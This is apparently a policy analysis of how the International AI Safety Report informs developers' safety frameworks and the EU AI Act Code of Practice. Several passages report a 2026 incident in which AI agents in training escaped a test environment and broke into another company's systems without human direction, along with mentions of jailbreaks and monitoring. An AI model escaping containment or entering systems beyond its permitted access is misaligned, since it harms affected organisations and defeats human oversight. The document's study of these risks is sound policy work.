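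Bengio's account has changed too. In the press release, speaking as co-chair of the UN Panel, he listed much the same three conditions for loss of control as the 2026 edition does (capability, harmful aims and opportunity), and said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were in training and evaluation, so the incident did begin in something like a laboratory, but it reached systems that other people depended on. This is an important change from the first key update, which described the evidence for deceptive behaviour as coming mainly from laboratories.

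A less alarming explanation, which the UN Panel calls the default interpretation, is that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as finding failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. If these failures were the main cause, the incident reflects the opportunity OpenAI gave the agents more than their abilities, and better security might have contained them.

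The panel is more worried about the agents' goals. Its brief distinguishes between a system that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge and one that competently pursues a goal its user doesn't share. Greater capability tends to reduce the first system's mistakes but can make the second system's behaviour worse. Better security would limit the damage but would not remove this problem.

An official who needs an up-to-date sentence could write that, as of September 2026, AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems without human direction, but that there was no public report of a system that people could not stop. This is more specific than the Report's sentence and less likely to mislead worried or sceptical readers.

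### What faster updates would cost

The simplest remedy would be to publish key updates more often, or at least space them more evenly. Bengio's team published two updates and a full edition in less than four months, between October 2025 and February 2026. It appears to have published nothing in the eight months since, during which the coding figure became outdated and the Hugging Face incident happened. An update in August could have covered both. But each update takes the time of more than a dozen writers, the panel and the senior advisers, and most of these people have other jobs.

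A living document, revised whenever the evidence changes, would be faster still. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has moved in this direction. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) promises progressive updates throughout the year and thematic briefs on new developments. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident came out on 21 September, about two months after the events. The panel published it as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post later versions at the same address, with the earlier ones listed below.

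When a living document is updated, a passage that a company or regulator has cited may change. Keeping the old versions solves this problem, but not the problem of review. If the Report's writers changed the text every month, members of its expert panel would have to read every change or accept that the Report might contain claims they had never seen. In the second case, governments that support the Report because their nominee has read it would have less reason to support it.

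Dating the findings would take almost no effort. The first key update does this for Humanity's Last Exam, giving the 26% figure "as of August 2025". The launch article for the same update shows why dates matter. It reported that the 50% time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, while the update gave an increase from 18 minutes to over two hours "over the past year". Both can be right, but the update's version makes progress look more than twice as large. The half-hour claim would have been much safer to quote if it had included the month, the success rate and the doubling time in the same sentence.

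Readers can see from a date that a finding may be outdated, but not whether it is. For their most important findings, the writers could also state what new evidence would make them reconsider. For loss of control, they might have named an agent that leaves its test environment and enters outside systems without human direction. The panel could have reviewed that condition along with the rest of the report before publication. When the Hugging Face incident became public in July, Bengio could have issued a short note that the condition had been met, and left the full reassessment to the next edition.

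## How AI developers use the report

Many frontier developers know the Report well. The 2026 edition compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies, eight of which also reviewed its draft. It is much harder to show that any of them has acted differently because of the Report.

Different grades of use need different kinds of proof. A *citation* is the easiest to establish, because the document names the Report, but it may mean little, since a company can add a footnote to a policy it has already settled. *Shared wording* means that a document uses the same terms or categories as the Report. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the texts, but the resemblance doesn't show who borrowed from whom, or whether both took the term from somewhere else. The dates of the documents can help settle this.

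*Reliance* means basing a decision on a finding of the Report. The best proof would be a company's own explanation. For example, a company might say that it kept a filter on its chatbot because the Report found the evidence on novices too uncertain to justify removing it. If the company gives no such explanation, one can still ask whether it would have had the same reason for its decision without the finding.

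### What developers' own documents show

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, does not name the Report, although Anthropic wrote this version after reviewing the draft of the Report's 2026 edition.

Anthropic's policy shares some vocabulary with the Report, including "threat models" and "capability thresholds". But Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023, eight months before the interim report, and introduced the term "capability thresholds" in October 2024, three months before the first full edition. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. METR had introduced the idea of such policies earlier that year, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Report therefore probably took much of this vocabulary from the developers and METR.

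When companies explain their decisions, they point to their own experience and tests. Anthropic (2026) justified the third version of its policy with lessons from more than two years of running the earlier ones. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), citing its test results and expert assessments. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, so the February report could have served as background at most.

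| Document | Date | Relevant content | Grade of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Capability thresholds and threat models; no mention of the Report | Shared wording, probably not borrowed from the Report |
| OpenAI, framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | A list of dangerous capabilities to track, including biological and chemical ones | Shared wording |
| Anthropic, announcement of policy 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | The company's experience with earlier versions as the reason for change | Reliance not shown |
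| OpenAI, statement on cyber capabilities | August 2026 | Test results and expert assessments as the reason for caution | Reliance not shown |

No frontier developer appears to have attributed a threshold, a safeguard or a release decision to the Report in a public document. No developer seems to have cited it in a framework or a policy submission either, but this is less certain, because a single footnote is easy to miss among the many system cards (documents that describe a new model and its tests), risk reports and letters to governments that the companies publish.

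People at these companies may use the Report without leaving any public trace. For example, an analyst might read it before choosing which risks to test for. But the most important decisions need information that the Report can't provide. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse after release. At each stage, the company needs to know what one particular model does, often before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

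### The twelve frameworks

The Report examines developers' documents far more visibly than developers use the Report. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish a Frontier AI Safety Framework. The 2026 edition compares the first 12 frameworks from companies that made these commitments, and METR's list has the same 12 companies. The table below condenses the comparison. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

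| Developer | Risks covered | Response at the higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | High: safeguards and security controls. Critical: halt development until they meet a stricter standard |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | CBRN; autonomous AI research; cyber, under assessment | Stronger deployment or security standards; the highest levels not yet defined |
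| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Early warning alerts tied to critical capability levels |
| Meta | Cyber; biological | High: do not release. Critical: stop development |
| Amazon | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research | No public release without suitable mitigations |
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy | Further review and mitigations |
| NVIDIA | Cyber; CBRN; persuasion; unlawful discrimination | Detailed assessment, which an independent committee must approve |
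| Cohere | Malicious use; harm in ordinary use | Extra mitigations suited to the product and its use |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Heightened safeguards for scenarios such as terrorism |
| Magic | Cyber; AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons | Further tests and mitigations, or a halt to development |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse | Do not deploy |
| G42 | Biological; cyber; autonomy and manipulation | Maximum safety and security measures |

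Most of the companies worry about weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can work or do research on its own. Cohere is unusual in giving equal space to harms from ordinary use, such as illegal discrimination or insecure code. The companies also attach different consequences to similar labels. Meta will not release a model it rates "High", while OpenAI may release one with safeguards. A journalist who calls two models "high risk" may therefore be comparing quite different judgements.

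### If-then commitments, step by step

To make an if-then commitment, a developer starts with a threat model and turns it into a threshold, such as a model being able to meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer also decides in advance which safeguards it will add if a model reaches that threshold.

The developer then tests each new model. Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they ask questions about laboratory problems or use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Some developers try to leave a margin for error. Google DeepMind has early warning alerts, and Anthropic's policy required a sixfold buffer until October 2024, when the company dropped the figure because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support one.

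The simple formula doesn't settle what to do when test results are inconclusive. Read literally, the commitment requires nothing in that case, because nobody has shown that the model crossed the threshold. Developers chose a more cautious reading in 2025. Anthropic found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for weapons, but could not rule out that more testing would find some, so it released the model with stronger protections. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent. Google DeepMind added mitigations after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning alert for biological and chemical risk.

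In these cases, the "if" condition had in effect become "unless we can rule it out". In February 2026, Anthropic faced similar doubts about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It decided that the model had not, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

After adding safeguards, a developer usually assesses the risk that remains. It may write a safety case or ask a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, to try to get around the safeguards. Its executives then decide whether to release the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

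### How quickly the comparison aged

The comparison in the Report's 2026 edition lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, three weeks after the edition came out, and has revised the policy four more times since. Someone who relies on the edition for Anthropic's commitments will get several of them wrong.

The biggest change is to the "then". Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This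 argument is serious, but every developer can make it about the others.

Some of Anthropic's commitments don't depend on what its competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that the company will keep at least its existing "ASL-3" protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These protections include access and security controls, and *classifiers*, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

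Other commitments now also depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic has committed to delaying development as needed if it has developed, or will soon develop, a model that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control. This commitment applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. An outsider would need to know a good deal about Anthropic's competitors to tell whether the commitment applied.

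Anthropic also stopped tying future thresholds to fixed lists of safeguards. It now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model is safe, without specifying which tests and controls would support it. This suits a field that changes quickly, but it also makes it harder for readers to tell when the company has broken a commitment, because a missing item on a list is easier to see than a weak argument.

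OpenAI's row in the table may soon be out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

### Do the frameworks work?

Bengio and colleagues call the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies have, but say their effect is uncertain. Most of the frameworks were recent, little information was public, and no standard outside audits existed. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some of them much better than others.

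The 2026 edition also reports that the frameworks rarely contain explicit numerical limits on risk like those in the rules for aviation and nuclear power. Such a limit would state how likely a given harm may be. The thresholds that the report's comparison lists for xAI and Magic are benchmark scores, which measure what a model can do. A developer could set its threshold at 70% on a test of virology questions without knowing how a model with that score would affect the chance of an attack.

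Outside reviewers have found similar weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on what they had documented. The median score for having an executive whose job is to manage risk was 0%. Anthropic got 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company may manage risk better or worse than its documents suggest, but outsiders have little other evidence.

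The companies have since improved their frameworks, partly because legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and the EU. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller versions in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But it finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

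Some of the most specific evidence on compliance comes from a company's own disclosure. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some of them without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the added risk minimal, and it was probably right. A company that never publishes such a disclosure may have fewer lapses or may be less candid.

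### One finding and several thresholds

The 2026 Report found that AI systems perform very well on laboratory questions relevant to biological weapons, but that how much they actually help novices remains uncertain. To act on this finding, a developer has to turn it into a threat model and a threshold. The table compares the Report's material with one threshold from OpenAI, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and two from Anthropic's current policy.

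| Part of the threat model | The Report | OpenAI: High | Anthropic: known weapons | Anthropic: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Novices" with little prior knowledge | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Pathway | A diagram of the general stages | Creating a known threat | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Designing a new agent and deploying it |
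| Baseline for uplift | Internet access alone, in the studies it reviews | Tools available in 2021 | None in the definition | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Severity | No level set | Severe harm | Potential for catastrophic damage | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Amount of help | No level set | "Meaningful" | "Significant" | Enough to replace one of the world's few leading specialists |

The definitions are similar, but a model could meet one without meeting the other. A model that helped people make a known toxin but not spread it might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment. An engineering graduate who has never studied biology fits Anthropic's description of the actor, but it is debatable whether that person has a "relevant" background in OpenAI's sense.

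The Report's comparison is limited, as Google DeepMind's framework shows. The Report says that the framework covers CBRN misuse and has early warning alerts, but does not give the actor or the baseline. A regulator could learn from the 2026 edition that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an alert, but not whether OpenAI would have rated the same result "High".

The baseline deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 100 people a year try to make a weapon, that 0.1% of them would succeed with the tools of 2021, and that 0.3% would succeed with a new model. The model then adds

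100 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.2

successes a year, or one every five years. Now suppose the company uses its competitors' models as the baseline, and that these have already raised the chance of success to 0.28%. The same model adds only 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years. Nothing about the model has changed, but the company can now describe its contribution as a tenth of what it was.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Each company could truthfully claim to add very little risk while total risk kept rising. A fixed baseline, such as 2021 or 2023, prevents this. Anthropic allows arguments about its marginal risk elsewhere in its policy, but it must also assess the absolute risk. If such an argument plays a major role in the risk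 report, Anthropic's board and an oversight trust must approve the report.

The pathway to harm also determines which safeguards are worth having. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. It reasoned that the danger from novices arises when large numbers of people can use a model without safeguards, and that this is more likely to happen through a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets around the safeguards, than through theft. A company worried mainly about a small team of expert terrorists might have decided the opposite. The Report could not have settled the question, because it does not rank these pathways.

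The Report identifies several questions that developers should treat as unsettled. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers faster or gives novices a chance of succeeding that they did not have before. Researchers have studied chemical weapons less than biological ones, although Anthropic and OpenAI each cover both with a single threshold. Tests usually cover one tool at a time, while an attacker might combine several. The difficulty of getting equipment and materials may still stop most people, but developers have had to judge this for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* treats access to laboratories and materials as a barrier, but not an absolute one.

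### The case for a common baseline

Developers could agree to start their threat models from the Report's account of the evidence. The best reason is that, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy, companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Each company now chooses both its evidence and its threshold, so an outsider can't easily tell why two companies reach different conclusions. If both had to respond to the same findings, their remaining differences would be easier to identify.

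A common starting point would also make it harder for developers to cite only the studies that suit them. A developer that wanted lighter safeguards could cite early experiments in which AI gave novices little or no significant help, while another developer could cite a later experiment in which a model without safeguards helped a great deal with substitute tasks. The Report presents both and explains that the earlier studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants and tested models that are now out of date. A company that cited only the early experiments would have to explain why it had left out the rest.

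Anthropic already commits to publish a risk report every three to six months, with its criteria for choosing threat models, its evidence and its reasoning about the remaining risk. With little extra work, it could add a page that lists the International AI Safety Report's main findings and gaps on each threat, and explains where the company disagrees and what newer evidence it has. Other developers could do the same without changing their thresholds.

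### The objections

The objection that the Report is too general to be useful is correct about thresholds, because the Report gives no probability of an attack, no minimum severity and no account of what "meaningful" help would be. Publishing a detailed pathway could help an attacker, and the Report notes that researchers already withhold some test results for this reason. But a developer can keep its pathway confidential and still answer a public list of uncertainties.

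Speed is a harder problem, because a company might release several models between two editions, and its newest test results will nearly always be more relevant than last year's review. Developers should therefore be free to depart from a finding when they have newer evidence, as long as they show what it is. A company that kept a weak safeguard because the last edition had not yet found a danger would be misusing the Report, and any agreement to use it should rule this out.

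The third objection is that the Report relies partly on the developers' own evidence. This is hard to deny for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite five sources for their statement that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, and all five come from companies. The sources for their graph of AI performance on weapons-related tests also come from companies. The experiment that found AI substantially helped with weapons-related tasks comes from the same Anthropic document as the company's explanation for strengthening the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic cited the Report on this point, it would partly be citing its own evidence with the added authority of an international panel.

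The Report draws partly on companies' own results, so a developer could cite its own reassuring result from the Report as an independent finding. Alarming results are less of a concern, since few firms exaggerate the dangers of a product they want to sell, though some critics suspect that they do so to make it seem powerful. The Report gives some protection by marking company sources with an asterisk and by including outside work, such as the study of virology troubleshooting. A developer that cites a finding from a company source should keep the asterisk.

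Common threat models could also lead developers to make the same mistakes. If every company prepared for the same novice with a science degree, all of them might overlook the same unexpected attacker. OpenAI's rules on which dangers to track show how this could happen. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. These rules are a sensible way to limit the work, but they would exclude dangers that nobody can yet measure, and the Report exists largely because of such dangers. Developers would do better to share a minimum list of evidence and questions, and each keep adding other threats to it.

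On balance, the Report would make a good common baseline for evidence, but it would work poorly as a baseline for thresholds. The objections about generality and speed apply mostly to thresholds. Reliance on evidence from companies is a problem for both uses, and only more independent testing would solve it.

### Proposals for shared threat models

No published proposal for shared threat models appears to name the Report as their basis. The nearest thing to a common template is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. It has sections on safeguards, test quality, monitoring after release, outside assessors and who is responsible for each risk. A company could adapt it but would still have to fill in its own models and judgements.

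The developers could also do this work together through the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, the security of AI systems and frontier frameworks. The forum's board has members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which together have test results that no outside group can match. The forum has also funded a study of how much AI helps novices in practice, which had not reported its results when the 2026 edition went to press. A threat model from this group would probably be better informed than anything the Report's writers could produce from public sources. Outside reviewers would need access to the underlying results, because otherwise readers would have no more reason to trust the threat model than they now have to trust each company's framework.

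## How the EU AI Office uses the report

The EU AI Office has a stronger legal reason to use the Report than any company does. It supervises providers, the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Several of the providers' duties under the AI Act depend on what scientists know about risk. But the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice does not mention the Report, even though Yoshua Bengio helped write both.

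### Where the law depends on science

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 51 covers any model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview on a website that the Future of Life Institute runs. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for instance because it has very many users.

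The definition changes as the most advanced models improve, so the AI Office needs a current account of what those models can do. The compute threshold is easier to apply but is a weaker guide to capability, since developers can now make a model more capable without a larger training run. The Report has evidence on both current capabilities and these other ways of improving models.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The article doesn't list the risks or explain how to measure them. Article 56 leaves much of that to codes of practice. Article 68 creates a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties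 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

Recital 110 is the closest the Act comes to a scientific account of these risks. It lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but imposes no duty by itself.

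The recital's list closely follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries had published in October 2023. Its phrase "international approaches" cannot mean the Report, because the European Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024, two months before the interim report came out.

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice, and doesn't limit the Office to approaches that existed in 2024. The International AI Safety Report, which received comments from nominees of 29 countries and the EU, would now be an obvious candidate.

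### From first draft to final text

The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the four working groups that wrote the Code, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The experts published the first draft in November 2024. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024), lists alignment with the AI Act and international approaches as one of their six guiding principles. Nearly a thousand stakeholders then joined the discussions.

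The 2025 edition came out two months after that draft and six months before the final Code, so the drafters had time to use it. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, was the basis for the last round of comments. Its safety section applied only to providers of models with systemic risk, and the final Code's safety chapter has the same limit. The AI Office now assesses signatories against the final text, so a reference in a draft could show what the drafters had read but would not be binding.

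That final text is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), dated 10 July 2025. The chapter does not name the International AI Safety Report anywhere, including in its recitals, glossary and appendices, though it does refer to other outside work. It cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights as an example of relevant guidance, and it mentions the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a possible source of information on risks.

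The Code shares some of the Report's concerns. In one recital, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where "the lack or quality of scientific data" prevents a complete assessment. This is close to the evidence dilemma, but it favours early action more than the Report does. The precautionary principle has been part of EU law for decades, so the drafters could have included it without the Report. The Code shares wording with the Report but doesn't cite it, and nothing in its text shows that it relied on the Report.

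### The Code's risk steps

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code of Practice has to carry out a full assessment of the model's systemic risks. The table shows where the Report could help. The last column lists the organisations and publications, other than the AI Act, that the Code names at each step.

| Step | What the signatory does | What the Report could add | Outside sources named |
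|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks (Measure 2.1) | Lists risks the model could pose, and always includes four specified ones | A checklist, with evidence on each risk | The AI Office, its scientific panel, the network of safety institutes |
| Build scenarios (2.2) | Describes how each risk could lead to harm | The stages of a cyberattack or a weapons project | None |
| Gather evidence (3.1 to 3.5) | Reviews research and forecasts, tests the model, estimates probability and severity, plans monitoring | A review of research and scenarios up to 2030, but no probabilities for each harm | None |
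| Decide on acceptability (4.1 and 4.2) | Sets measurable risk tiers, adds a safety margin, goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Reasons to distrust test results, but no acceptable level of risk | None |
| Document (7.1 to 7.7) | Explains the decision to the AI Office in a Model Report and keeps it current | A common set of findings for companies to answer | RAND's report on protecting model weights |

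Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Every signatory must assess cyberattacks as a systemic risk, so the company doesn't have to decide whether they count as one. It writes a scenario in which a criminal gang uses the model to shut down a hospital's network, and then looks for evidence. Samwald and colleagues suggest using literature reviews, among other methods, and the Report is a literature review.

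The company would need to check the date of what it read. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, the 2026 edition found that criminals and state-associated attackers were using AI mostly to prepare attacks, and that AI systems were not yet carrying out attacks fully autonomously. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing the individual steps. A company whose scenarios all assumed human attackers would not have planned for this kind of attack.

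Under the Code, the company then estimates probability and severity. It may express both in words, such as "moderate", or give a percentage range for probability and a sum in euros for severity. The Report doesn't provide these estimates, so the company has to rely largely on its own tests.

The Code and the Report are hardest to reconcile on these tests. The Code requires signatories to ensure that their evaluations have *external validity*, meaning that the results are a good enough guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The Report's evaluation gap is a failure of external validity, so the Code requires something that, according to the Report, researchers often can't deliver. A company could cite the Report to excuse weak tests, and the AI Office could cite the same passage to demand more caution.

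The Office would have the better argument, because the Code already addresses uncertainty by requiring a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and for safeguards that attackers get around. To account for attackers, a company could start from the Second Key Update's finding that those with ten attempts succeeded about half the time. It would still have to decide how wide to make the margin. The Code allows this as long as the company defines its tiers by measurable capabilities and includes at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.

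The Model Report must give the reasons for going ahead and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. It must also include the results of relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. For its most capable models, a company generally has to update the Model Report every six months, or sooner if new developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

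This last rule could give the Report some legal effect even if no one names it. If a new edition described a study showing that a common test misses a dangerous skill, a company that had relied on the test might have to reopen its assessment. Strictly, the reason would be the study and not the Report, but the company could more plausibly say it had overlooked one paper among thousands than a finding in the Report.

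The AI Office could also use the Report more directly. When signatories identify risks, they must take into account information from the Office, its scientific panel, or other initiatives "endorsed for this purpose by the AI Office". The Office could endorse the Report under this clause, and every signatory would then have to consider it. There appears to be no public sign that the Office has done this.

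### Matching the risk lists

The 2026 edition has a section on each of the four risks the Code specifies, but its other four sections match only examples or contributing factors in the Code's appendix.

| Section of the 2026 edition | Nearest match in the Code | Mainly in the Code | Mainly in the Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical risks | Specified risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Radiological and nuclear weapons | Studies of how far AI helps novices |
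| Cyberattacks | Specified risk: cyber offence | A focus on large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Evidence of current criminal use; the difficulty of restricting attackers without slowing defenders |
| Loss of control | Specified risk: loss of control | Loss of the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, even if people can regain it | Experts' disagreement about likelihood |
| Influence and manipulation | Specified risk: harmful manipulation | A focus on large populations and powerful decision-makers | Flattery and emotional dependence in individual users |
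| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Examples: false or illegal content, intimate images | Radicalising content | Fraud with cloned voices |
| Reliability challenges | Contributing factors: made-up answers, unreliable performance | Treatment as a cause of other risks | Failures in everyday products |
| Labour market impacts | Example: economic security | Risks to the economy in general | Jobs and wages |
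| Risks to human autonomy | Example: public mental health | Mental health in general | Weakened skills and reliance on AI |
| No section | Examples: environment, privacy, discrimination, concentration of power, non-human welfare | All of these as possible systemic risks | Brief mentions of some of them |

A signatory must include the four specified risks in its list of systemic risks for every model. Showing that a model is about as safe as an accepted reference model lifts some duties, such as independent external testing, but not this one. The signatory only has to consider the examples for its list, and may conclude that they are not systemic. A company with a popular companion chatbot could therefore give users' emotional dependence less weight than the Report's new section on autonomy suggests.

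The Code and the Report also define loss of control differently. The Report counts only cases where control is hard to regain, a condition that neither the Code nor the UN Panel includes. The Code covers any case where people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, so the Hugging Face incident arguably meets the Code's definition but not the Report's. A compliance team that copied the Report's definition into its risk assessment would leave out incidents that the Code covers.

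Samwald and colleagues sort the sources of systemic risk into a model's capabilities, its propensities and its circumstances, such as its access to tools. The 2026 edition gives much the same conditions for loss of control. The Code came out seven months before that edition, so its drafters can't have taken the idea from there, and researchers had discussed AI risk in similar terms for some time.

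The 2025 edition is more useful for the examples in the Code's appendix because it has sections that the later edition leaves out. A company that follows the Code needs both editions, and must look elsewhere for material on non-human welfare, which has never had a section in the Report.

### The people who worked on both

Nine people led the work on the Safety and Security chapter, and four of them also appear in the 2026 edition. The AI Office's scientific panel shares more people with that edition. The European Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, at least ten of whom contributed to the 2026 edition or reviewed it informally. The table gives the main cases.

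| Person | Role in the Code | Role in the Report | On the scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, Working Group 3 | Chair | Yes |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, Working Group 3 | Lead writer in 2025, adviser in 2026 | No |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, Working Group 4 | Senior adviser in 2026 | No |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, Working Group 4 | Informal reviewer in 2026 | Yes |
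| Matthias Samwald | Chair, Working Group 2 | None listed in 2026 | Yes |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | None as chair or vice-chair | Chapter lead in 2026 | Yes |
| Charlotte Stix | None as chair or vice-chair | Writing group in 2026 | Yes |
| Fredrik Heintz | None as chair or vice-chair | Senior adviser in 2026 | Yes |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | None as chair or vice-chair | Informal reviewer in 2026 | Yes, as chair |

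The other four panel members among the informal reviewers are Miles Brundage, Adam Gleave, José Hernández-Orallo and Marius Hobbhahn. The EU also has a seat on the Report's own Expert Advisory Panel. The EU's nominee for the 2025 edition, Juha Heikkilä, came from the AI Office, though Bengio and colleagues limit that panel's role to technical feedback.

The report probably had some influence on the Code. Bengio and Privitera finished the 2025 edition while leading a working group on the Code, so they would have had the report in mind during drafting. They could have raised its evidence in meetings without the Code citing it. The Code may also have influenced the 2026 edition, since Schaake advised on that edition after helping to write the Code.

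Bengio's working group dealt with technical ways to reduce risk. Samwald's group had the main responsibility for identifying and assessing risks, and neither Samwald nor his two vice-chairs appear among the contributors to the 2026 edition of the Report. These roles don't support a simple account in which Bengio wrote the Report's risks into EU law. The chairs also had to deal with comments from companies, governments and civil society. In their joint statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Showing that a finding of the Report changed the Code would require a record of the drafting or a statement by someone who took part.

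Advisers can also bring ideas from the Report into the AI Office in ways that nobody else can check. A company can read and dispute a page that the AI Office cites, but if an adviser recalls that page in a meeting, the company may never learn where the argument came from.

### Since enforcement began

In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its scientific panel during the year to August 2026, in which providers had duties but the AI Office lacked its full powers, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

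Incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations were the first test of the new powers. *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 25 August that the EU considered loss of control one of the most serious security risks. The scientific panel held a special meeting about such incidents on 9 October. Its members also discussed self-improving AI systems and whether people can still monitor how models reason.

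By mid-October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen said the Commission had asked all the major AI companies about their safety and security measures, The Straits Times reported in *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*.

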